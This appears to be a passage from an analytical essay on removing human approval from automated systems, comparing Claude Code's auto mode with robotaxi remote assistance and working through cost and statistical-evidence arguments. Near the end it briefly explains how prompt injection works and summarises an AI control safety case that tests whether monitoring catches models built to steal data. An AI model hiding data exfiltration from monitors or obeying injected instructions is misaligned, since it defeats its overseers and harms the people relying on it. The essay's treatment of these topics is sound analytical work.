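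These figures are a much weaker argument against asking for approval at all than against asking about every command. A developer could respond to fatigue by replacing two hundred prompts with five worth reading. Auto mode partly does this, since explicit "ask" rules still force a prompt and a user can still require a plan first. But someone has to write those rules, and a user who has just been freed from constant prompts may not think to add any back.

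### An automated check in the person's place

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said that Anthropic's staff had been using auto mode since January. The company released it as a research preview to customers on its Team plan for businesses on 24 March. At that point, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In June, customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in.

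On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Large businesses and cloud customers got more time. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, extending the change well beyond programmers. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan and cloud provider for people working interactively in a terminal or in VS Code, a widely used code editor.

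In March, an administrator on a Team plan had to enable auto mode in Claude Code before it could run. Since August, it runs unless an administrator disables it. The default for users also changed in August. Programmers who had never touched the settings approved commands one by one at the start of the month, but by the end most commands ran without their approval. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default applies, and it doesn't change the mode for anyone who had already set Manual mode as their default.

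Whether auto mode removes a safeguard depends on how the user handled permissions before. For the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, it adds a check where there was none. It also suspends very broad allow rules, such as the one for `python`, while it is on. For a programmer who read every prompt, the company's engineers called the switch "arguably a regression". They wrote that auto mode was meant for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. The August default puts careful and careless users in the same mode. Anthropic justifies this with tests in which auto mode did at least as well as ordinary manual review, but these compare it with the average user rather than the careful one.

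Auto mode still leaves some decisions to a person. By default, it blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging a code change that no human has approved. The user can permit many of these in the conversation, but has to name the particular action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't specific enough, because it doesn't name the branch of code whose history the agent could overwrite. If the check keeps blocking the agent, the ordinary approval prompts return.

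Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, which the permission settings don't govern. Claude Code sometimes stops to ask what the user wants, much as a Waymo car asks for help when in doubt. In the February study, the agent asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called this an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to do it. Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's instructions depend on them.

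Auto mode therefore removes most of the questions that rules require the agent to ask and discourages those it would ask because it is unsure, whereas Waymo kept the people who answer its cars' questions. The automated check may catch a dangerous command that results from a misunderstanding, but it cannot supply the answer the user would have given.

### Employers, and the review at the end

Several of Anthropic's business customers have adopted auto mode. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a health company, made it the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Nuro, one of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey about their remote staff, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and receives finished code changes in the morning.

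Nuro's engineers review what those agents propose after the work is done, so nobody needs to be awake to supervise them or make decisions while the agents work. This works for code because a proposed change doesn't affect the product until somebody merges it. But reviewing the proposal doesn't address what an agent did along the way, such as sending data to the wrong place.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) set out how an employer might make the choice deliberately. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, they rate an agent once for what it can do and again for what the organisation allows it to do. The ability rating only sets an upper limit on the permission rating. If the risk at that limit is unacceptable, the organisation moves the agent down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even with a person fully in charge, the organisation should not deploy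 the agent in its current form.

At Zheng and colleagues' middle level, which they nickname "eyes on", an agent may act without explicit approval if people can reverse the action or otherwise limit the damage. This includes a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled project, because people can restore the old version, but not an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. At the next level, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses to stay at the middle level or below, although they rate advanced coding agents as capable of the higher one.

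Under this scheme, a single setting is too crude for a coding agent, because the same agent may edit a file, which is easy to undo, and then change a live database, which may be impossible to reverse. Auto mode makes a similar distinction by allowing most edits inside a project and blocking certain irreversible actions, but it applies the same rules to every customer until an administrator adjusts them.

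### Whether approval is a stage

Anthropic still offers manual mode and has not announced an end to manual approval. In its August post, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and it warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The company has changed the approval step from the normal way of working to an option for cautious people and sensitive jobs, without ever calling the step temporary.

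Wu came closer to that in July, when she told Willison that her team was trying to move to "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop". She meant code review, in which somebody reads a finished change before it goes into the product, not permission prompts. At first, people reviewed every change to Claude Code. The team then identified parts of the code where its automated reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues" and stopped requiring human review there. When something goes wrong, the team finds the change responsible and adds it to the tests that the automated reviewer must pass. This took more than six months, and named people still review all changes to the most critical code.

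This resembles the staged removal of safety drivers more than anything in the history of permission prompts. The team ran the human and automated reviewers side by side, compared them, and withdrew the human from one area at a time. But the 100% figure can only cover issues that somebody found, and once people stop reviewing an area, the team learns of a missed fault only when it causes trouble. The project also matters to anyone who relies on review at the end to replace approval along the way, because the company that makes the agent is now removing that review from part of its own work.

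In the February study, Anthropic also described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledged that this measures task difficulty in an idealised test with no real consequences, and is not comparable with how long Claude Code runs in practice. The word "overhang" still suggests that people should close the gap by giving agents more autonomy. But people may have good reasons, such as a 50% success rate, to give an agent less freedom than it could handle.

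By July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar pair of settings, Full Access and Auto-review, the second of which replaces the person with an automated reviewer. Anthropic is therefore not the only company that lets software replace the human approver, though the settings alone don't show how many people use them or whether OpenAI regards human confirmation as temporary.

### Agents that trade, and the case for keeping a person

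Approval matters most where an action can't be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It classed only 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly three quarters of all the sampled actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, but Anthropic regards that figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

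The sample includes agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit, apparently with little human direction. They scored an average of 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, so they are weak evidence that people already let agents spend money unattended. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, perhaps partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. But an agent also has the most chances to go wrong on complex tasks.

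Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy. Their argument does not depend on people being good at approving commands. If auto mode catches more dangerous commands than a tired programmer does, people will leave agents running for longer and give them more important work, and total harm could rise even as the harm per action falls. Anthropic expects agents that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common.

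Anthropic argues against a narrower proposal, that regulators should require a person to approve every action. It says such a rule "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The evidence on fatigue supports Anthropic's criticism of the rule. But its own standard would be hard to meet with agents that run overnight, while their users are asleep.

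Claude Code in auto mode is not fully autonomous in the sense that would most trouble Mitchell and colleagues, because a person usually starts the work, can stop it and can forbid particular actions. Their objection is weaker for a coding agent confined to a project that its user can restore from a backup than for an agent that trades with real money. But it takes into account that removing the approver changes the amount and kind of work people give the agent, which the comparison with a tired approver leaves out.

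## The commercial case for removing the human

A robotaxi company pays its safety drivers by the hour, so removing them cuts its costs. The maker of a coding agent doesn't pay the customers who approve the agent's actions, but it can still gain from removing the approval step. A customer who answers fewer prompts can run the agent for longer, and many customers pay according to use.

A robotaxi company also needs to remove the human more than an AI agent company does. A robotaxi with a safety driver has all the costs of a taxi, plus those of the sensors, computers and engineers, so it can hardly undercut an ordinary taxi until the company removes the driver. But a coding agent that asks permission for every command can still save a programmer hours of work.

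### An hour of remote work for every 340 miles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, and its cars drove over four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about one hour for every 340 miles driven.

If every moving car had a driver, covering four million miles at an assumed average of 15 mph, including stops, would take about 267,000 hours of work, 23 times as many as the remote staff work. The ratio would be 34 at 10 mph and about 14 at 25 mph. These ratios are lower than Waymo's 43 cars per remote worker because they exclude cars that are parked or charging.

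If drivers and remote workers each cost an illustrative $25 an hour, drivers would cost about $16.70 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, and remote workers about 74 cents. Removing the driver would therefore save nearly $16 a ride, even after paying the remote staff. Doubling the number of cars per remote worker would save another 37 cents a ride, and closing the remote centres altogether would save at most 74 cents.

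On these assumptions, Waymo has already made most of the saving and has much less to gain from removing its remaining remote workers. But the total cost of remote staff still grows with the fleet. At $25 an hour, they would cost about $100 million a year for 20,000 cars if the ratio of cars to workers stayed the same.

The calculation leaves out most of the people who keep the cars running. Waymo's February letter to Senator Markey describes remote workers as a "relatively small portion" of the staff supporting the fleet. It also lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, depot managers and professional drivers who test the technology. An ordinary taxi needs repairs too, but its driver also refuels it, notices when the back seat is dirty and moves the car when it is in the way. A robotaxi company has to pay others to do this work, so it saves less than the driver's wages.

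Counting only the hours on duty also underestimates the payroll. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees on 40-hour weeks, and more to cover holidays, sickness and training. Waymo retrains its remote workers every six months and gives 45% of them a random drug and alcohol test every three months. Those costs would apply to drivers as well, so they probably change the ratio less than the assumed speed does.

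A company that runs a humanoid robot under full teleoperation pays an operator for every hour the robot works, so it saves on labour only if the operator costs less than a worker on site. If the robot can work alone 90% of the time, one operator could in principle serve ten robots, and at 99%, a hundred. Real numbers would be lower because robots sometimes need help at the same time.

### What the companies tell investors

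Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reports its staffing ratio to investors as a measure of efficiency. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), its chief technology officer said the company was on track for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of the year, and credited better driving software. The finance chief said the company had been cutting operating costs, including remote assistance, charging, ground support, maintenance, insurance, parking and network costs.

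Pony.ai also reported that its newest cars had reached break-even on "unit economics" across Guangzhou, meaning that the income from each car covered the cost of the car and of running it. Each car brought in 299 yuan (a little over $40) a day from 23 orders, after discounts and refunds. A driver's wages would have to come out of that amount. At one remote assistant per 30 cars, the cars covered by each assistant's post bring in nearly 9,000 yuan a day, so the business model depends on one person serving many cars.

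On its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Pony.ai told investors that the number of vehicles per worker had "improved significantly" for both its remote and ground teams, which lowered its costs per car. It did not give the new ratio in its prepared remarks. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, Peng says that the number of staff per vehicle will not rise significantly even if the fleet expands rapidly. That is a modest promise, since the company would still have to hire in step with the fleet if the ratio stayed constant.

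Better ratios have not made Pony.ai profitable. In the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $65.7 million on revenue of $36.2 million. Its gross profit was $6.4 million, so its direct costs were about $30 million. If those costs include the wages of remote staff, cutting the wages could not have made the company profitable. Even with no direct costs at all, it would have lost about $36 million because of spending on research and overheads. An AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) puts the company's break-even point at 40,000 to 50,000 vehicles. It had about 2,000 in mid-2026.

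In May 2025 Aurora announced driverless truck deliveries in Texas. A few weeks later the truck maker PACCAR asked it to put a person in the driver's seat because of prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora agreed but insisted that the truck did not need the person for safety and that the person would not operate it. An observer still costs about as much as a driver, and the Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, a column from the Financial Times, points out that the investment case looks worse if the company must pay someone to sit in each truck.

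### When an approval step pays for itself

Reviewing an action costs time whether or not the action is harmful. The benefit comes only when an action would have caused harm and the reviewer stops it. An approval step therefore pays for itself when

cost of a review < chance that the action is harmful × share of harmful actions that reviewers catch × average loss from a harmful action.

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-second review costs about $0.17. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones. They would then prevent one harmful action for every 20,000 reviews. At that rate, approval is worth the money only if the average harmful action would do more than about $3,300 in damage.

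All the figures are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The table below changes one or two at a time. The 5% catch rate comes from hired testers in Anthropic's experiment who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The 89% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked in the same experiment.

| Situation | Cost per review | Harmful actions | Share caught | Approval pays if the average loss exceeds |
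| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | $0.17 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | about $3,300 |
| Tired reviewer | $0.17 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about $33,000 |
| Each prompt costs two minutes of concentration | $2.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $40,000 |
| An automated check has already stopped 89% of harmful actions | $0.17 | about 1 in 91,000 | 50% | about $30,000 |
| The agent asks only about risky actions | $0.17 | 1 in 100 | 50% | about $33 |

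A good automated check makes the human reviewer about nine times harder to justify on cost, because it leaves fewer harmful actions for the person to find. This assumes that people catch the same share of the harmful actions they review with the check as without it. They may catch a larger share if they have information the software lacks, such as that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of the accounts, or a smaller share if the remaining harmful actions are well disguised.

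The last row shows the cost of keeping a few approval prompts. A prompt before the agent deletes a database can save more than it costs, even if prompts before routine tests do not.

The formula also omits some drawbacks and benefits of human review. It does not count the time the agent spends waiting for an answer, which may matter more than the ten seconds if the programmer has gone to lunch, or the harmless actions that reviewers refuse by mistake. It also omits the money a reviewer may save by noticing that the agent has misunderstood the job, even when the command itself is safe. The average loss can mislead too, because a small business may survive a hundred losses of $3,000 spread over several years but not a single loss of $300,000.

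### When somebody else pays for the mistake

The rule leads to a different result when the person who saves reviewing time does not bear the whole loss. For example, a coding agent might expose the personal records of its user's customers, who would then have to deal with the resulting fraud.

In the starting example, with an average loss of $10,000 of which the user bears a tenth, reviewing costs the user about $3,300 over 20,000 actions and prevents one loss. Society gains about $6,700 overall. But the user avoids only $1,000 of the loss and ends up about $2,300 worse off, so a user who cares only about money will turn approval off.

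If the user bears only part of the loss, the user's break-even point is the original figure divided by the user's share. For a user who bears a tenth of the loss, it rises from about $3,300 to about $33,000. Between those two amounts, removing the approval step saves the user money but causes a net loss for everyone combined.

Robotaxi companies face the same temptation, since pedestrians and other drivers share the risk of a mistake. Liability is the usual remedy. If a company has to fully compensate everyone it harms, its break-even point is the same as society's. The two differ when victims can't prove what happened, can't afford to sue, or never learn that a machine caused the harm. The legal status of a remote worker therefore affects how much human attention a company can profitably buy.

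The agent's maker doesn't spend time reviewing the agent's actions for the customer and usually bears only part of the loss from a mistake, but it can earn more when the agent runs more. Makers may still be careful about removing approval steps, since a notorious accident would lose them customers. But these incentives mean that a maker's view of how much approval is right needs checking against the interests of the people who would suffer the loss.

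### Output outruns review

Human checking can shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it, as a study of one company shows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

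The company met its target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this rise came from AI by comparing the change in developers' output after they took up the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

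The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, even though the share they reviewed fell to 68%. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get an approval with no comment. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

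A reviewer may read a simple change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention. But the changes don't appear to have become simpler, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The available measures showed no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results give a manager some reason to think the company had been doing more human review than it needed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the measures don't capture security holes, service failures or code that will be hard to understand later. The share of reversals can also fall while their number rises, if the total number of pull requests grows faster. The company may also have labelled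 safer changes as AI-written.

The figures also cast doubt on the idea that human review is too expensive. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44 pull requests a month, the April figure comes to about $19 per pull request, enough to pay for 19 minutes of review at $60 an hour. A company spending this much to write a change could probably afford to have somebody read it, but it can't easily find experienced reviewers as fast as it can buy more computing.

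Reviewing may also take longer when AI has written the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If that holds more widely, AI increases both the number of changes to review and the work each one takes.

Evidence from public code is more mixed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often steering an agent rather than assessing its code themselves. Many public projects have no customers to answer to, so their review habits may be a poor guide to a bank's.

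*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI research code. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with a trace. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

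### Reasons to keep paying people

Some human help is part of what the customer is buying. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. Yu Fei, a remote assistant, spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. The cars had already done the safety-critical part, but a passenger in a stopped, driverless car during a hailstorm would want to hear from someone, and might not book another ride if nobody called.

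Customers and suppliers can also insist on a person without having to prove that the person makes the machine safer. The truck maker PACCAR did this with Aurora, because its name would be on any truck that crashed. A company buying a coding agent can similarly require human sign-off before a change reaches its customers, particularly if it has promised them that people check its software.

Insurance and liability also discourage a company from removing people if they make it pay more when it does. Insurance is one of the running costs that Pony.ai lists to investors. If an insurer charged less for a car or an agent with competent human backup, the discount would offset part of the backup's wages. If it charged the same either way, the company would keep all the money it saved by removing the person, unless its accident rate raised later premiums.

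Reputational damage is harder to price. After a single bad incident, a company can lose its permit, or regulators can impose new rules on all its competitors. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary, regulation tightened after Baidu's robotaxis stalled en masse in Wuhan, and the tighter rules slowed expansion across the industry. A company considering one fewer remote worker per shift can calculate the saving exactly but can only guess at the loss.

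### Does an assistant share the blame?

The legal position of remote workers matters for cost as well as fairness. Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that robotaxi companies call these workers "assistants" partly to avoid responsibility for the workers' mistakes.

If a person causes a crash by failing to take reasonable care, the victim can sue them for negligence and can usually sue their employer too. If only a machine made the mistake, the victim has to bring a product liability claim, which Koopman, who says he is not a lawyer, describes as expensive, difficult and favourable to car companies. He argues that a company therefore benefits if it can show that no person was driving, even when a person's bad answer led to the crash.

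Koopman makes the point with an imaginary streetcar that steers itself along a fixed route, so the driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. A driver who goes on red and causes a crash is responsible for it. Koopman then changes the job a little at a time. The driver moves to a remote office, and two buttons replace the pedals. Software takes over most of the lights while the remote driver watches. Later, the software becomes reliable enough to call the person only when it can't tell whether a light is green. Engineers then feed the person's answer into a machine-learning system, which is almost certain to move the streetcar when the answer is "go". In the last step, the company renames the person a "remote assistant" without changing the technology.

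According to Koopman, the only basis for treating the person as no longer responsible is that the company says so. He thinks anyone whose advice is very likely to affect how safely the vehicle behaves still has a duty of care.

The companies reply, as they did to Markey, that the software is in charge and can reject advice. Aurora and Waymo both cite the definition of remote assistance from an industry consortium, which Aurora helped to create. Waymo adds in its letter that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its programme in 2025. The audit also covered whether the work met that definition. Koopman answers that the engineering standard behind these terms excludes safety from its scope and was not written to settle who has a legal duty of care.

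Waymo told the Financial Times columnist that it "would be responsible for the liability imposed on it by law" after a collision. This helps victims by giving them a large, solvent company to pursue. But it doesn't settle Koopman's question, because he and the industry disagree about what liability the law should impose.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and automated cars as normal. Koopman also thinks that asking for help in a strange situation is a useful feature rather than a sign of failure. He objects, however, to a company relying on a person's judgement while denying that the person has any responsibility for it.

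His argument is strongest where the software can't check the advice, such as advice about the colour of a light. Figures on how often that happens would help settle the dispute, but the companies have withheld their intervention figures from Markey.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use "agency laundering" for the wrong that can arise when people obscure their moral responsibility by inserting technology into a decision. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) warns that granting AI systems legal personhood would let people blame an AI agent for what they had set it to do.

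An approval step can shift the blame in the opposite direction. When a programmer approves a command that destroys a customer's data, the agent's maker can point out that a person approved it. That may help the maker in a dispute even if the programmer, on the two-hundredth prompt of the day, had no real chance of spotting the danger. The maker then spends little to keep a human in the process, and safety improves little. Koopman's test would suit this case too, since it depends on how much the person's answer really affected what happened, whatever the company calls that person.

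## What evidence would justify removing the human

Anyone deciding whether to remove the human needs to know how often the system would fail without one. Serious failures are rare, so a dangerous system is almost as likely as a safe one to run for a short period without any. A simple statistical rule gives the length of failure-free operation needed to begin to distinguish the two.

### The rule of three

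Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record is. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

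Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to automated cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Waymo's fleet, which drives over four million miles a week, covers that distance in about 16 months.

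That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate to within 20%. Driving that far would take Waymo about 40 years at its current pace. Injuries are much easier to study because police reports record about 70 for every death. Fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough.

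For a software agent, 30,000 actions without harm would support a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful. If one action were harmful, it would take about 47,000 actions to support the same claim. Agents would take 30,000 actions in a day if 300 programmers each gave an agent ten prompts and each prompt set off ten actions. But at a rate of one harmful action in 10,000, those agents would take three harmful actions a day, so many companies would want a much lower rate.

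It is harder to establish that the 30,000 actions were harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for drug trials with no recorded side effects, but only after checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Harm from a coding agent can be harder to notice than a car crash, because an agent that copies a password to the wrong place may leave no sign for months.

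### When 30,000 trials are really 100

Suppose the 30,000 actions came from 100 sessions of 300 actions each, and that the agent does harm only when it misunderstands the job at the start. The company has then observed 100 trials, not 30,000. The upper bound is 3% of sessions, which is far less reassuring than 0.01% of actions. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, since some mistakes affect a whole session and others only a single command.

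*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each mile carries the same risk regardless of what happened on the others, and calls this an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. The approximation works less well for rare events that affect many cars together. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars all met the same problem with the same software. A million earlier miles without incident would have revealed nothing about that weakness if none of them included a power cut.

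Copies of an AI model also share weaknesses that attackers can look for. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it against every copy of the agent, so a clean record from before the attack is a poor guide to the failure rate during it.

### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo has published crash results for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The true reduction in the second category could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

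To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers have to correct for differences in how each group's crashes are reported. Until 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. Waymo takes its human benchmark from police and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also increases the human count of injury crashes, because by one federal estimate 32% are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

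*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers left the human figures as the police recorded them and excluded minor robotaxi incidents. They read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that test, even counting the "maybes". Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas.

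The two analyses produce very different human crash rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers, all areas | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, all areas | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Reduction | 90% | 76% |

The human crash rate Waymo uses for San Francisco is five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the rate by only about half, and the rest of the gap probably comes mainly from weighting the benchmark towards dense districts, where people crash more. Pairing the figure less favourable to Waymo from each column, 0.67 for Waymo and 1.49 for humans, is unfair to the company but still gives its cars 55% fewer injury crashes. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that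 the cars crash less, though the percentage depends a great deal on the method.

When Teoh and colleagues count all crashes that a person would have reported, with or without injury, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco falls to 35%. In Austin, its rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. About half of Waymo's cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

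Critics also object to the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that favours less car-dependent cities, calls the human safety bar "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating that average does not make a car safe. Waymo tests its cars against a stricter standard, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits where the result applies but doesn't undermine it, since the human benchmark covers similar roads.

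Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation, but the company says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes. The total also combines miles from every version of Waymo's software, whereas the calculation assumes a car whose failure rate stays the same.

Most importantly, Waymo drove all these miles after it had removed the driver. The results show that the decision turned out well in the cities where Waymo operates, but the company didn't have them when it made the decision. Remote assistants also helped the cars during these miles. The results are therefore evidence about removing the supervisor while keeping the decider, and don't show how the cars would perform if Waymo closed its remote centres.

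### What Waymo could have known beforehand

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove about 74,000 driverless miles there that year. At the human crash rate in Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix, 0.14 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. A year without an injury crash would have been likely even if the cars were several times as dangerous as human drivers.

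The evidence accumulated slowly. Waymo passed one million rider-only miles in January 2023 (*First Million Rider-Only Miles*, 2023). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.14 million miles driven through the end of October. Human drivers are involved in 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a company would need about 14 million miles without one to show that its cars do better. Waymo's driverless record couldn't have supported that claim until more than three years after the public launch.

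The first release therefore had to rest on other evidence. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers, and over 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. The company has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

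Waymo combines such evidence in a safety case, whose main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support it, Waymo divides hazards into groups, sets a standard for each and tests every new version against those standards before release. It then uses the later crash record to check whether this process works. This check is reasonable for a company entering its sixth city, but it can't help one preparing to remove its first driver. Waymo's outline also omits the values of the standards, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't judge by how much a version passed.

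UL 4600, a US safety standard for automated products, sets out what such an argument should cover, but doesn't set a number of miles that a company has to drive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the standard as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind a safety claim. The paper also mentions a related approach, Assurance 2.0, which requires the developer to explicitly address "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail.

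A safety case for a coding agent might claim that the agent can safely test a company's database software without anyone approving its commands. The argument could be that the agent can reach only a copy of the database, which the company can restore within minutes. The evidence would be the access settings and a successful restoration. One defeater would be a password in the project folder that also opens the live database, so the company would have to look for one before relying on the argument.

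*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) is a more ambitious attempt, arguing that a hypothetical agent inside an AI company won't smuggle out sensitive information. To test this, a team builds models designed to steal data and checks whether the company's monitoring stops them. The argument depends on the team trying hard enough, on the monitoring working as well in real use as in the test, and on the developer extrapolating cautiously from the results. The sketch shows what a developer would have to prove, but it is not evidence that any existing agent meets that standard.

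### How much good engineering can save

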